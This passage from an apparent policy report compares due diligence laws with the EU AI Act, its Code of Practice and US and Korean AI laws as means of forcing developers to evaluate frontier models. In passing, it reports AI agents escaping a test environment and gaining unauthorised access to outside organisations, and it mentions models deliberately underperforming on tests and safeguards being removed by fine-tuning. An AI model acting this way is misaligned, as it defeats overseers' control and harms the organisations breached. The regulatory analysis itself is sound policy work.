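| Complaints by autumn 2025 | 557, of which 76% fell outside the law |
| Complaint cases BAFA took up and closed by late summer 2025 | 46, with no orders, fines or warnings |
| Checks on BAFA's own initiative in 2024 | 851 |
| Routine checks opened in 2025 | 308, against a plan of about 1,100 |
| Own-initiative checks opened from January to May 2026 | 13, all prompted by tip-offs |
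| Fine proceedings closed from January 2025 to May 2026 | 14, not all of which necessarily ended in a fine |

Three quarters of the complaints failed at the first stage, partly because workers abroad often can't tell which German company they are producing for, or whether the law covers it. Companies don't have to disclose their suppliers, and BAFA publishes no list of covered companies. Someone whose diagnosis was revealed by a chatbot would have an easier time at this stage, because she would know whose chatbot it was.

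BAFA closed 164 routine checks in the first five months of 2026. It found a breach in 14 of them and made comments in 103. Since November 2024 it has focused these checks on whether companies carry out a regular risk analysis and have a policy statement.

### The German loosening

On 26 September 2025 Germany's economics ministry instructed BAFA to stop examining companies' reports and to impose fines only for serious allegations. The German government explained that an allegation is serious if any protected right has actually been violated. A bill before the Bundestag would write a similar limit into the act.

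This limit removes most of the threat behind a duty to test, because skipping an evaluation leaves a risk unexamined but does not itself violate anyone's rights. If Arden had its branch in Munich and the LkSG covered leaks of medical data, BAFA could fine Arden once the model had revealed someone's diagnosis, but not for releasing the model without evaluating it. BAFA could still investigate Arden and order it to comply, because the government did not change those powers.

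BAFA also has fewer people to enforce the law. In August 2025, 84 of its staff were working on it. By July 2026, according to the German government, 40 were, and BAFA had temporarily moved 43 others to different work, including 19 to subsidies for electric cars. It had also given up developing a database of risks.

ZDFheute concluded in August 2026 that the ministry was systematically weakening BAFA's checks, and *Wirtschaftsministerium sabotiert Lieferkettengesetz* (van Rinsum, 2026) reported staff shortages and instructions from above. The government replied that BAFA had reassigned the staff on its own responsibility and was fully carrying out its legal tasks. It is hard to accept that BAFA was fully carrying out those tasks, because the government's own figures show that it received 137 formal complaints between January and late June 2026, opened 85 checks in response, and closed three.

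### How precise must a French risk map be?

France has no supervisor for its act. Anyone with a legitimate interest, usually a union or a campaign group, can send a company a formal notice and, if it does not comply within three months, ask a court to order compliance. The Paris Court of Appeal first ruled on the merits of such a case on 17 June 2025. Linklaters' *French Duty of Vigilance Law* noted that several other cases were pending.

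The union Sud-PTT sued La Poste, the French state-owned postal company, over undocumented workers in its subsidiaries. In December 2023, the court of first instance found La Poste's 2021 vigilance plan inadequate. The appeal court confirmed shortcomings in four parts of the plan, including a risk map that was too general, according to the law firm Gide. Peters & Peters, another law firm, reports that La Poste had to draw up a proper risk map, assess subcontractors according to the risks it showed, consult the unions on an alert mechanism and publish a system for monitoring its measures. The union had asked for a penalty of €50,000 for each day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, but the courts imposed none.

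The appeal court accepted that a map can be short and need not mention every risk. But the map must identify, analyse and rank the most serious risks precisely, and "distinctly and independently of the measures implemented", according to a summary on the legal website Mondaq. The company therefore has to describe how dangerous an activity is before it describes its precautions.

A French developer's map might contain the entry "misuse of our models: low risk, because the models refuse harmful requests". "Misuse" is probably too general, since it covers everything from spam to nerve agents, and the entry also mixes the danger with the precaution. A map that followed the ruling would state how much the model could help someone make a pathogen and, separately, how well its refusals work. Capability tests measure the first and red-teaming the second. The ruling does not require either test, but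 a developer that had run neither would have little to put in the two entries.

### The first damages under the French act

On 12 March 2026, the Paris Judicial Court became the first court to award damages under the act, as Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen explain in *The Yves Rocher Judgment*.

In 2018 a Turkish subsidiary of the cosmetics group Yves Rocher dismissed 132 workers, many of whom had taken part in a campaign to unionise its factory. Yves Rocher's vigilance plans for 2017 and 2018 had covered risks at suppliers and subcontractors but left out its own subsidiaries. A court found the company at fault for this omission. A company may put the most serious risks first, but it needs a transparent method for ranking them and can't leave out a whole category of activities that the law covers. The court also did not accept that measures taken after the dismissals made up for the omission.

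This reasoning could apply to a developer whose map covered chip factories and data labellers but left out its own models, at least for harm that clearly results from its activities, such as a leak of medical records.

Of 81 former employees who sued, 72 had already settled, and the court awarded €8,000 each to six of the remaining nine. The union received €40,000 and two campaign groups received symbolic damages. The total of about €88,000 would not deter any company in the developer table above.

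The court's reasoning on causation matters more than the money. Yves Rocher argued that local managers had carried out the dismissals and that a better plan would at most have improved the chances of preventing them. The court asked instead whether the company could have foreseen the harm and had the power to prevent it. A 2012 audit, done before Yves Rocher bought the subsidiary, had warned that Turkish companies tended to obstruct unions. The court also inferred that Yves Rocher could have intervened effectively before the dismissals, because it did so afterwards. Bright and colleagues report substantial criticism of this reasoning, because it comes close to presuming that any failure to identify a serious risk caused the harm.

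### Norway's fines for missing paperwork

Norway's Consumer Authority (Forbrukertilsynet) can impose fines of up to 4 per cent of turnover or 25 million kroner, whichever is higher, but it has used this power sparingly. The law firm Wikborg Rein describes a fine of 450,000 kroner for a retailer that answered two information requests late. In February 2025 the Market Council, which hears appeals, overturned what appears to be the same fine because it doubted that two breaches of the rules were enough to justify one. The authority then dropped planned fines against six other companies, each of which had failed to publish its due diligence account two years running, according to its annual report, *Årsrapport 2025*.

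Three breaches of Norway's transparency law seem to be enough for a fine. In January 2026 the consumer authority, Forbrukertilsynet, fined Clockwork Bemanning, which supplies workers to the building industry, 150,000 kroner for not publishing a due diligence account in 2023, 2024 or 2025. According to the decision, *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr for brudd på åpenhetsloven* (2026), the fine was 0.3 per cent of the company's turnover. The company said that an employee who did not speak Norwegian had taken the authority's first email for a scam, and that others in the industry had not published accounts either.

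These fines were for missing or late documents, which an official can detect by checking a website or a calendar. To fine a developer for an inadequate evaluation, the authority would have to judge the quality of the work. It reports that some of its 2025 decisions dealt with the extent of the duty to carry out due diligence, so it has begun to address questions of substance. However, it describes guidance as its main way of getting companies to comply.

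### What the EU directive adds

Under the CSDDD, each member state must appoint at least one supervisor, which can demand information, carry out inspections, order a company to end a breach and impose fines. It can also take interim measures when there is an imminent risk of severe and irreparable harm, which could matter a great deal if a developer were about to release a dangerous model.

Outsiders can start the process by submitting a "substantiated concern", a complaint based on objective circumstances. If a researcher got pathogen instructions out of Arden's model, she could send the results to the Irish supervisor, which would have to assess her concern and tell her the outcome and its reasons. If she had a legitimate interest, she could ask a court to review the decision. The right to a court review may be as valuable as the right to complain, since BAFA had closed only three of its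 85 new complaint checks by late June 2026.

For a company with Anthropic's reported revenue for the first nine months of 2026, the cap of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would allow a fine of about $1 billion, far more than any penalty described above. A supervisor might not come near the cap, since the Norwegian authority set a penalty of 0.3 per cent of turnover for three years of ignored duties.

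FRA identifies three ways victims could get a remedy under the directive: from the company, through a supervisor, or by suing. The Omnibus I Directive weakened the third by deleting Article 29(1), the basis of the EU-wide liability regime. States must still guarantee full compensation where their own law makes a company liable. But according to the environmental law organisation ClientEarth, national courts no longer have to judge the company by the directive's standard of care.

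### Should states make companies liable anyway?

The Commission gave two reasons for the deletion, according to EAPIL's *How Omnibus Risks Opening a Major Gap in the Enforcement* (2025). It wanted to respect the differences between national liability systems and to spare companies the litigation risk of a harmonised one. The second reason is partly persuasive for frontier models, because a court ruling after a disaster would judge with hindsight how much testing had been "appropriate", and the directive gives developers no clear guidance on this in advance. But companies still face lawsuits under national law, and a developer that sells across the EU now has to consider up to 27 different sets of rules.

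Rühl (2026), in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, argues that states should introduce civil liability for breaches of due diligence whether or not the directive requires it, because private enforcement has advantages. Rühl adds that states should make sure victims can effectively pursue claims in European courts.

The French and German records support her. French unions and campaign groups obtained a better vigilance plan from La Poste and damages from Yves Rocher without a supervisor's help. The German act rules out civil liability for breaches of its duties, so complainants there depended on the supervisor, BAFA, which, unlike a court, a minister can instruct to hold back. But lawsuits usually need an identifiable victim, and both French cases took years.

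A legal opinion published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre argues that the amended directive still obliges states to provide some basis for liability, since its preamble relies on national law to fill the gap. The rival view is that states need only guarantee compensation where their law already makes the company liable. Initiative Lieferkettengesetz (2026) argues that German law does not yet ensure effective claims. A law firm's analysis likewise found national law insufficient in Luxembourg, where the directive will cover only 28 companies, according to woxx's *Il faut assurer l'effectivité de la directive* (2026).

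EU rules normally require a court to apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. The directive would have made an exception for victims outside the EU, but the Commission also proposed to drop that exception (Pannebakker 2025, *Under the Omnibus*). If Arden's model revealed the diagnosis of a woman in Kenya, an Irish court would now probably judge her claim under Kenyan law. The Paris court avoided this problem in the Yves Rocher case by holding that the French act applies even where foreign law would otherwise govern. That ruling concerned a parent company based in France, so it would be of limited use against an American developer.

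### Do the laws change conduct or produce paperwork?

The German government told parliament in July 2025 that studies, media reports and feedback from companies and campaign groups already showed positive effects of its due diligence law, but that it would collect systematic evidence only in a later evaluation (Bundesregierung, 2025). It had planned to finish one by mid-2026, but in October 2025 ministries were still discussing how to do it.

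The law firm ADVANT Beiten's *Update of German Act on Corporate Due Diligence Obligations in Supply Chains* (2025) reports that BAFA has judged that companies implement the law well or very well. This is weak evidence that workers are better off, because BAFA's routine checks concentrate on risk analyses and policy statements, so a company could score well for an excellent analysis of a factory even if conditions there had not changed.

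Companies do not seem to regard the duties as pointless. *Wie wirkt das Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetz (LkSG)?* (2025), a fact sheet from the German development ministry (BMZ), cites a survey in which only 8 per cent saw a need to reduce them. But the ministry published the sheet to argue for such laws, and companies that have already paid for compliance may want their competitors to pay too. Feld's finding that companies sent suppliers undifferentiated questionnaires suggests the opposite.

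The Yves Rocher case shows how hard it is to attribute a change in conduct to a law. The company commissioned an audit, replaced local managers and settled with 126 dismissed workers, all before anyone sent it a formal notice under the French law. Publicity, protests and Turkish proceedings may have brought about these changes without the law. A better test would compare companies just above a legal threshold with similar ones just below it, before and after the law took effect, using accident rates or wages rather than the companies' own reports.

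An equivalent test for AI would be whether developers covered by the law found and fixed more dangerous behaviour than other developers. Counting published assessments would not show this, since a developer could add a chapter on human rights to the safety documents it already writes without changing its testing.

### Could these authorities judge a model evaluation?

Suppose Arden finally runs an uplift study for its new model, with ten volunteers using a search engine and ten using the model. One volunteer completes the task with the search engine and three with the model. Arden reports that the difference is not statistically significant, which is true, and concludes that the model gives no meaningful help.

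A study of this size would nearly always miss even a large effect, but a supervisor without statistical training might still accept the study's result. If the model raised the chance of success from 5 to 25 per cent, a standard test would detect the difference only about one time in 20. A supervisor would also have to ask whether the volunteers knew how to use the model well and whether the task resembled anything a real attacker would do.

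BAFA's supply chain department had four lawyers among its 83 staff in June 2026. The government gave no figure for scientists or engineers. BAFA also licenses exports of sensitive technology, so it may have technical specialists in other departments. Norway's Consumer Authority has 142 employees, whose work mostly concerns marketing and disputes between shops and customers. Either agency could hire consultants or ask the EU's AI Office for help, but only if it recognised that it needed help.

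A supervisor would also have difficulty getting the access it needs to test the model. It could buy a subscription and try to get past the model's safeguards, but measuring the model's full abilities takes a version with its refusals switched off, which only Arden can provide. It is unclear whether the supervisor's power to investigate includes testing a company's model. French courts can compel a company to disclose the documents behind its risk map, according to Chambers' *Environmental Law 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers. That helps if Arden has test results it would prefer not to show, but not if it never ran the tests.

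Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle for a supervisor than for the public. Baker McKenzie's *First conviction of a company* explains that the first La Poste judgment let the company keep its detailed risk map confidential, provided the published version identified the risks precisely. The court also refused to order a full list of suppliers. By analogy, Arden could publish that its model might help with pathogens and keep the test questions and scores confidential. Outsiders would then depend on a supervisor that may not understand the information it receives.

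Arden's engineers, test records and servers may all be in the United States. The directive requires foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU whom the supervisor can contact, but it cannot give an Irish official the right to inspect an office in California. The supervisor would have to rely mainly on Arden's wish to avoid fines and keep its European customers.

Even a capable supervisor might be too slow.

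| Case | First formal step | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Poste | Lawsuit, July 2020 | Order upheld on appeal, June 2025 | Almost 5 years |
| Yves Rocher | Formal notice, April 2020 | Damages, March 2026 | Almost 6 years |
| Clockwork Bemanning | Website check, September 2023 | Fine, January 2026 | Over 2 years |

If the Irish supervisor took as long over Arden as the Norwegian authority took to impose a penalty over a missing web page, it would rule in early 2032 on a model released in October 2029. Developers often replace a model within months, so Arden would probably have withdrawn it by then. A ruling could still improve Arden's later evaluations, but only interim measures could realistically affect the release itself. To justify them, the supervisor would need evidence of imminent harm, which the missing evaluation might have provided.

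### Do written assessments help later lawsuits?

Defenders of due diligence laws can reply that a document may be useful even if the supervisor doesn't understand it. The British plan would create a record of what companies knew and how they responded, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *UK Human Rights Plans Could Bolster Claims With Paper Trail* expect that record to expose companies to more litigation.

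The Yves Rocher judgment is good evidence for this. The court relied on the 2012 audit, internal messages and a 2020 audit, done for the company, that noted its plan mainly dealt with the supply chain. In a case against Arden, the claimants would look for the biologists' warnings, the exam scores and the 60-page desk study, which would show that Arden had considered the pathogen risk and chosen not to measure it. If Arden fixed a leak of medical data the day after a newspaper reported it, a court could infer, as the Paris court did, that Arden had been able to prevent it.

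A developer might respond by writing less down, but the French ruling makes this risky because the court treated leaving out a risk as the fault. A developer that runs a test and ignores a bad result is in an even worse position. The threat of lawsuits therefore encourages developers either to test and act on the results or, where they can still claim that a danger was unforeseeable, not to test at all.

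Civil liability works much better for leaks and discrimination than for the gravest harms. If a model discloses someone's diagnosis, that person can sue, and the developer can afford to pay compensation. After an engineered epidemic, claimants would have to prove that the attacker had used the developer's model and that its help mattered. Even if they succeeded, the damages could exceed everything the developer owned. Because a company can't lose more than it owns, the threat of liability would deter it too little.

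Companies may also discard the records too early, since they need only keep them for five years unless proceedings are already under way. The Yves Rocher claimants sued in March 2022, almost four years after the first dismissals, and much of their evidence was older still. Luxembourg's national human rights commission has asked the government for longer retention periods for this reason. A person harmed by an AI model may need even more time, because she may not learn for years that it disclosed her personal records.

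## What do AI-specific laws require instead?

The EU AI Act expressly requires the developers of the most capable models to test them. California, New York and Illinois instead require large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. South Korea requires risk assessment, and the Council of Europe's AI convention leaves most of the detail to the countries that join it. These laws deal with pathogens and cyberattacks far more precisely than the CSDDD does, but they offer much less to a person whose medical records a model has leaked.

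### Which models the EU AI Act covers

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Most of its rules depend on what people use an AI system for, such as hiring or policing. General-purpose models have separate rules, and the strictest of these apply to models "with systemic risk".

Under Article 51, a model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may add models trained with less computing power. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, points out that developers know whether they have passed the threshold because they control how much computing power they use.

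The computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger, since better methods can produce a stronger model with less of it. But it is known before the model has any customers, whereas turnover comes later. The Act also applies wherever the developer is based, according to the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and it covers models that developers give away. Mistral or a laboratory with no revenue would therefore have to comply if it released a large enough model in the EU.

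Teichmann reports that one of the Act's main grey areas is when a company that adapts somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. A customer could download a model's weights and train it further until it stops refusing questions about pathogens, usually with a tiny fraction of that compute. The original developer therefore has to test how easily others could remove its safeguards.

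### The duty to evaluate

Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The developer must also conduct and document adversarial testing (red-teaming), and assess and reduce systemic risks. According to the preamble, the developer should evaluate the model in particular before first putting it on the market.

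Arden's 60-page desk study would not satisfy Article 55. A supervisor would only have to show that Arden had not evaluated the model, which is much easier than proving an assessment inadequate under the CSDDD. The Act therefore passes the working test for a mandate.

However, the article is short and does not list the tests. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not signed, but it still has to comply with Article 55.

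### What the Code of Practice adds

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, goes through the safety chapter measure by measure. Signatories must always consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks, especially on critical infrastructure
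- harmful manipulation of people or decision-makers

They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. For each risk they find, they write scenarios of how the harm could happen, then evaluate the model and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

The developer must complete the full process before release. During development, it runs lighter, often automated tests at points it sets in advance, such as after a certain amount of further training. It must repeat the full process if its reasons for accepting the risk may stop being valid, or if people start using the model in a substantially different way.

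The Code sets much more exact standards for the quality of a test than any due diligence law. Evaluators must try to bring out everything the model can do, with at least the skill of the people who might misuse it, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They need access to versions without safeguards where appropriate, and at least 20 working days for most tasks. Their teams should combine technical skill with knowledge of the field relevant to the danger, such as virology. The Code gives a relevant PhD or three years' experience as indications of competence. Results must be reproducible and hold outside the test.

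Arden's uplift study with two groups of ten volunteers would be hard to defend under these rules, although the Code sets no minimum number of participants. Arden would also have to red-team its filters, because the Code requires tests of whether users can get around safeguards and whether they weaken over time.

Arden also could not rely on the reassuring study of its previous model. The Code lets a developer do less when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. To qualify, the new model can score at most slightly higher than the old one on the relevant quick tests, but Arden's new model scores much higher on science exams.

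Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model counts as similarly safe or nobody suitable responds to a genuine search, such as a 20-day public call. It is not yet clear who counts as suitable. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about this question held by the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the Office also asked experts for advice on "embedded" evaluations. After release, the developer must give enough independent researchers free access to the model's most advanced versions. It may not take legal action against those who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules.

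### Deciding whether to release, and reporting

Each signatory sets its own limits in a safety framework. It defines measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and explains which levels it will accept. It may continue developing or selling a model only if the risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. If the risk becomes unacceptable, it must respond, for example by adding safeguards, restricting use or taking the model off the market.

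The Code is clearer than the CSDDD about what should follow a bad result, because its signatories have already agreed not to go ahead. But each signatory sets its own limit, and a generous one would let it release a fairly dangerous model without breaking its commitment.

Developers send the AI Office a model report by the time they release a model. The report must explain why the developer decided to release the model and describe the tests, the scoring and any outside evaluations. It must also include five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. With those samples, an official could see, for example, that the testers had asked vague questions and accepted the first refusal. Developers of the most capable models must normally update the report at least every six months.

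Arden could submit the report on the morning of the release and sell the model that afternoon, because the report doesn't need approval. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 days late if it sends an interim one. The public sees less, since developers publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

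If something goes wrong, the first report to the authorities is due within a fixed time after the developer becomes aware of it:

| Incident involving the model | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

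The developer must also name the people responsible for managing these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a legal analysis of this commitment and a checklist for developers. It separates overseeing risks, managing them from day to day, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is adequate. At Arden, the executive who wants to launch the model in October could not be the only person to decide whether the pathogen tests were good enough.

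### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

Developers of new models have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, access and evaluate models, and order developers to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying in September that it can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

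Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission run its own tests on a model when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It remains unclear whether regulators have this power under the CSDDD. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate the model and fine a developer that refuses access. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes a group of 60 independent specialists who can alert the AI Office to systemic risks.

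The office used its powers within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers before the office, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. He had found the office "very cooperative" before August.

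The requests followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents and that the AI Office judged them insufficient. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models.

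In November the Commission went back to both companies to ask how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter to EU leaders that month, which Uuk summarises, called on the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

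The office still has few people for this work. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, and that the Commission has proposed adding 38 more. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Even so, 38 safety specialists are probably more than any supervisor of a due diligence law could assign to a model evaluation.

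The office's independence is a more serious concern. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, warns that the office is part of the Commission and has no legal personality or protected budget. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Donald Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". A recall of an American model would probably bring a similar response.

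### Does the AI Act protect fundamental rights?

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk to include actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security and society as a whole. The Code lists data privacy and freedom of expression as examples of these rights, and discriminatory bias as one source of risk. So in principle, the duty to evaluate covers much the same rights as a human rights due diligence assessment.

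The rest of the definition narrows this considerably. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through companies and products that rely on the model. An engineered epidemic easily meets these conditions. A model that reveals one woman's diagnosis may not, because much weaker models also repeat their training data and one disclosure does not affect a market. Arden could reasonably conclude that leaks are systemic only if they are widespread. A victim in Kenya faces another difficulty, because Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level", whereas the CSDDD covers harm wherever it happens.

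Most human rights also fall outside the four risks that signatories must always consider. Of the four, manipulation comes closest to a traditional civil liberties concern. The developer decides whether bias or privacy problems pose a systemic risk, much as Arden would choose its own areas for in-depth assessment under the CSDDD.

The Act addresses everyday harm to rights mainly by requiring assessments from some organisations that use high-risk systems. They must finish the assessment before using the system and send the results to the authorities. The Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments that FRA helped draft, and Uuk reports that the duty will apply from 2 December 2027. Graux and colleagues doubt that the Act's methods suit the purpose. They argue that it extends the logic of product safety to human rights, where compliance is harder to check than, say, the strength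 of a cable.

### What the EU changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Unlike the Omnibus I Directive, it kept the rules that matter most for frontier models. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by 12 months for AI built into regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site, concludes that the regulation rolled back nothing already in force.

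Since 2 December 2026, the amendment has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Both bans concern harm to identifiable people. A developer that had never tested what its image model produces would struggle to show that the model complied.

According to a summary by the European Parliament, the AI Office has also gained sole authority over many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, even if the model and the system come from different companies in the same group. The officials who examine Arden's model could therefore also examine Arden's chatbot.

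### California: publish a policy and follow it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

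A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model's weights. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent of any outside involvement.

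SB 53 doesn't prescribe a test, so whether a developer can legally skip one depends on what its own framework promises. Suppose Arden's framework promises an uplift study for every new model. If Arden released its model without one, California's attorney general could show that it had broken the law on the day of the release. If the framework promised only a review by experts, the 60-page desk study might be enough.

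Developers therefore have a reason to promise little. The requirement to publish their frameworks works against this, because customers, journalists and competitors can compare them, and a company whose rivals all run uplift studies would face pressure to explain why it does not. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These pressures may work while a few well-known companies lead the industry, but would have less effect on a developer that cares little about its reputation.

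The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers only single incidents in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A model that helped someone poison 20 people would fall below the threshold, as would almost any leak of medical records.

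Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of reportable incident involve actual injury or a catastrophic risk, so a developer might not have to report that its agent broke into another company's computers if nobody was hurt. Under the EU's Code, it would have five days to report a serious breach. California is stricter about models that a company uses only internally, because large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from such use.

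The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. At the revenue Anthropic reportedly told investors it earned in the third quarter of 2026, it would take in $1 million about every eight minutes.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows a similar model. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

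The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to requiring evaluations. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with rules closer to California's. A developer would have needed to know what its model could do to defend a release under the original bill, so the amendments removed the strongest reason to test.

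Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit makes it harder for a developer to publish an impressive policy and ignore it. But an auditor who checks a company's work against its own framework will have no grounds to object if the framework promises weak tests and the company ran them.

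### Can Washington override the states?

The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. A proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that burden AI development.

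An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override one, and a court could strike one down, for example because it burdened trade between states. New York is going ahead with registration. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. A bill that removed state rules without replacing them should be harder to pass in the new Congress. Replacing them with a national testing duty may not face the same difficulty, and that duty might require more than SB 53 does.

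### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's act has applied since 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems trained with more computing than a threshold the government has set at 10²⁶ operations, if they also meet conditions about how advanced they are and how seriously they could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. Companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of such a system, have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

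The article does not mention model evaluations, so a Korean supervisor would have to argue that the duty to "assess" requires testing, as an Irish supervisor would under the CSDDD. The Korean argument would be easier, because the duty concerns a particular AI system rather than the company's whole business.

Another provision, closer to human rights due diligence, requires companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care and lending, to make an effort to assess its effect on fundamental rights beforehand. The maximum fine is just 30 million won, about $20,000, and for the safety duties it applies only after a company has ignored a government order. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

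### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. A state must also ratify the convention to be bound by it, and the convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

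The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the AI instrument closest in spirit to the UN Guiding Principles. Article 16 requires states to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of the severity and probability of harm and, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights may be affected. They must also require, "where appropriate", tests of AI systems before first use and after significant changes. States must also provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations.

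The convention binds states, so a developer would have a duty only under a national law that implements it. Each state must address the risks that private companies create, but may choose between applying the convention's principles to those companies and taking "other appropriate measures". A state could decide that a voluntary code was enough. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

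The treaty also excludes research on systems that are not yet in use, unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception makes sense in light of the summer's incidents. The treaty would cover a test in which an agent could reach real hospitals, but not an uplift study in a closed room.

In November 2024 the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted HUDERIA, an optional method for such assessments. The assessor first looks at the system's purpose, design and setting to see which rights it could threaten, and decides whether a fuller assessment is necessary. The assessor then consults the people who may be affected, rates each possible harm by its probability and the UN's three measures of severity, and plans how to deal with it. The assessor repeats the process as the system or its setting changes.

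HUDERIA could make the results of a test more useful. A developer that found its model marked down applicants with foreign names would have a method for rating that harm and a reason to talk to the applicants. But the method starts from a particular system in a particular setting, so it suits a welfare office better than a developer whose model has thousands of uses. It also doesn't explain how to test whether a model can help make a nerve agent.

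### Where the AI laws are weak

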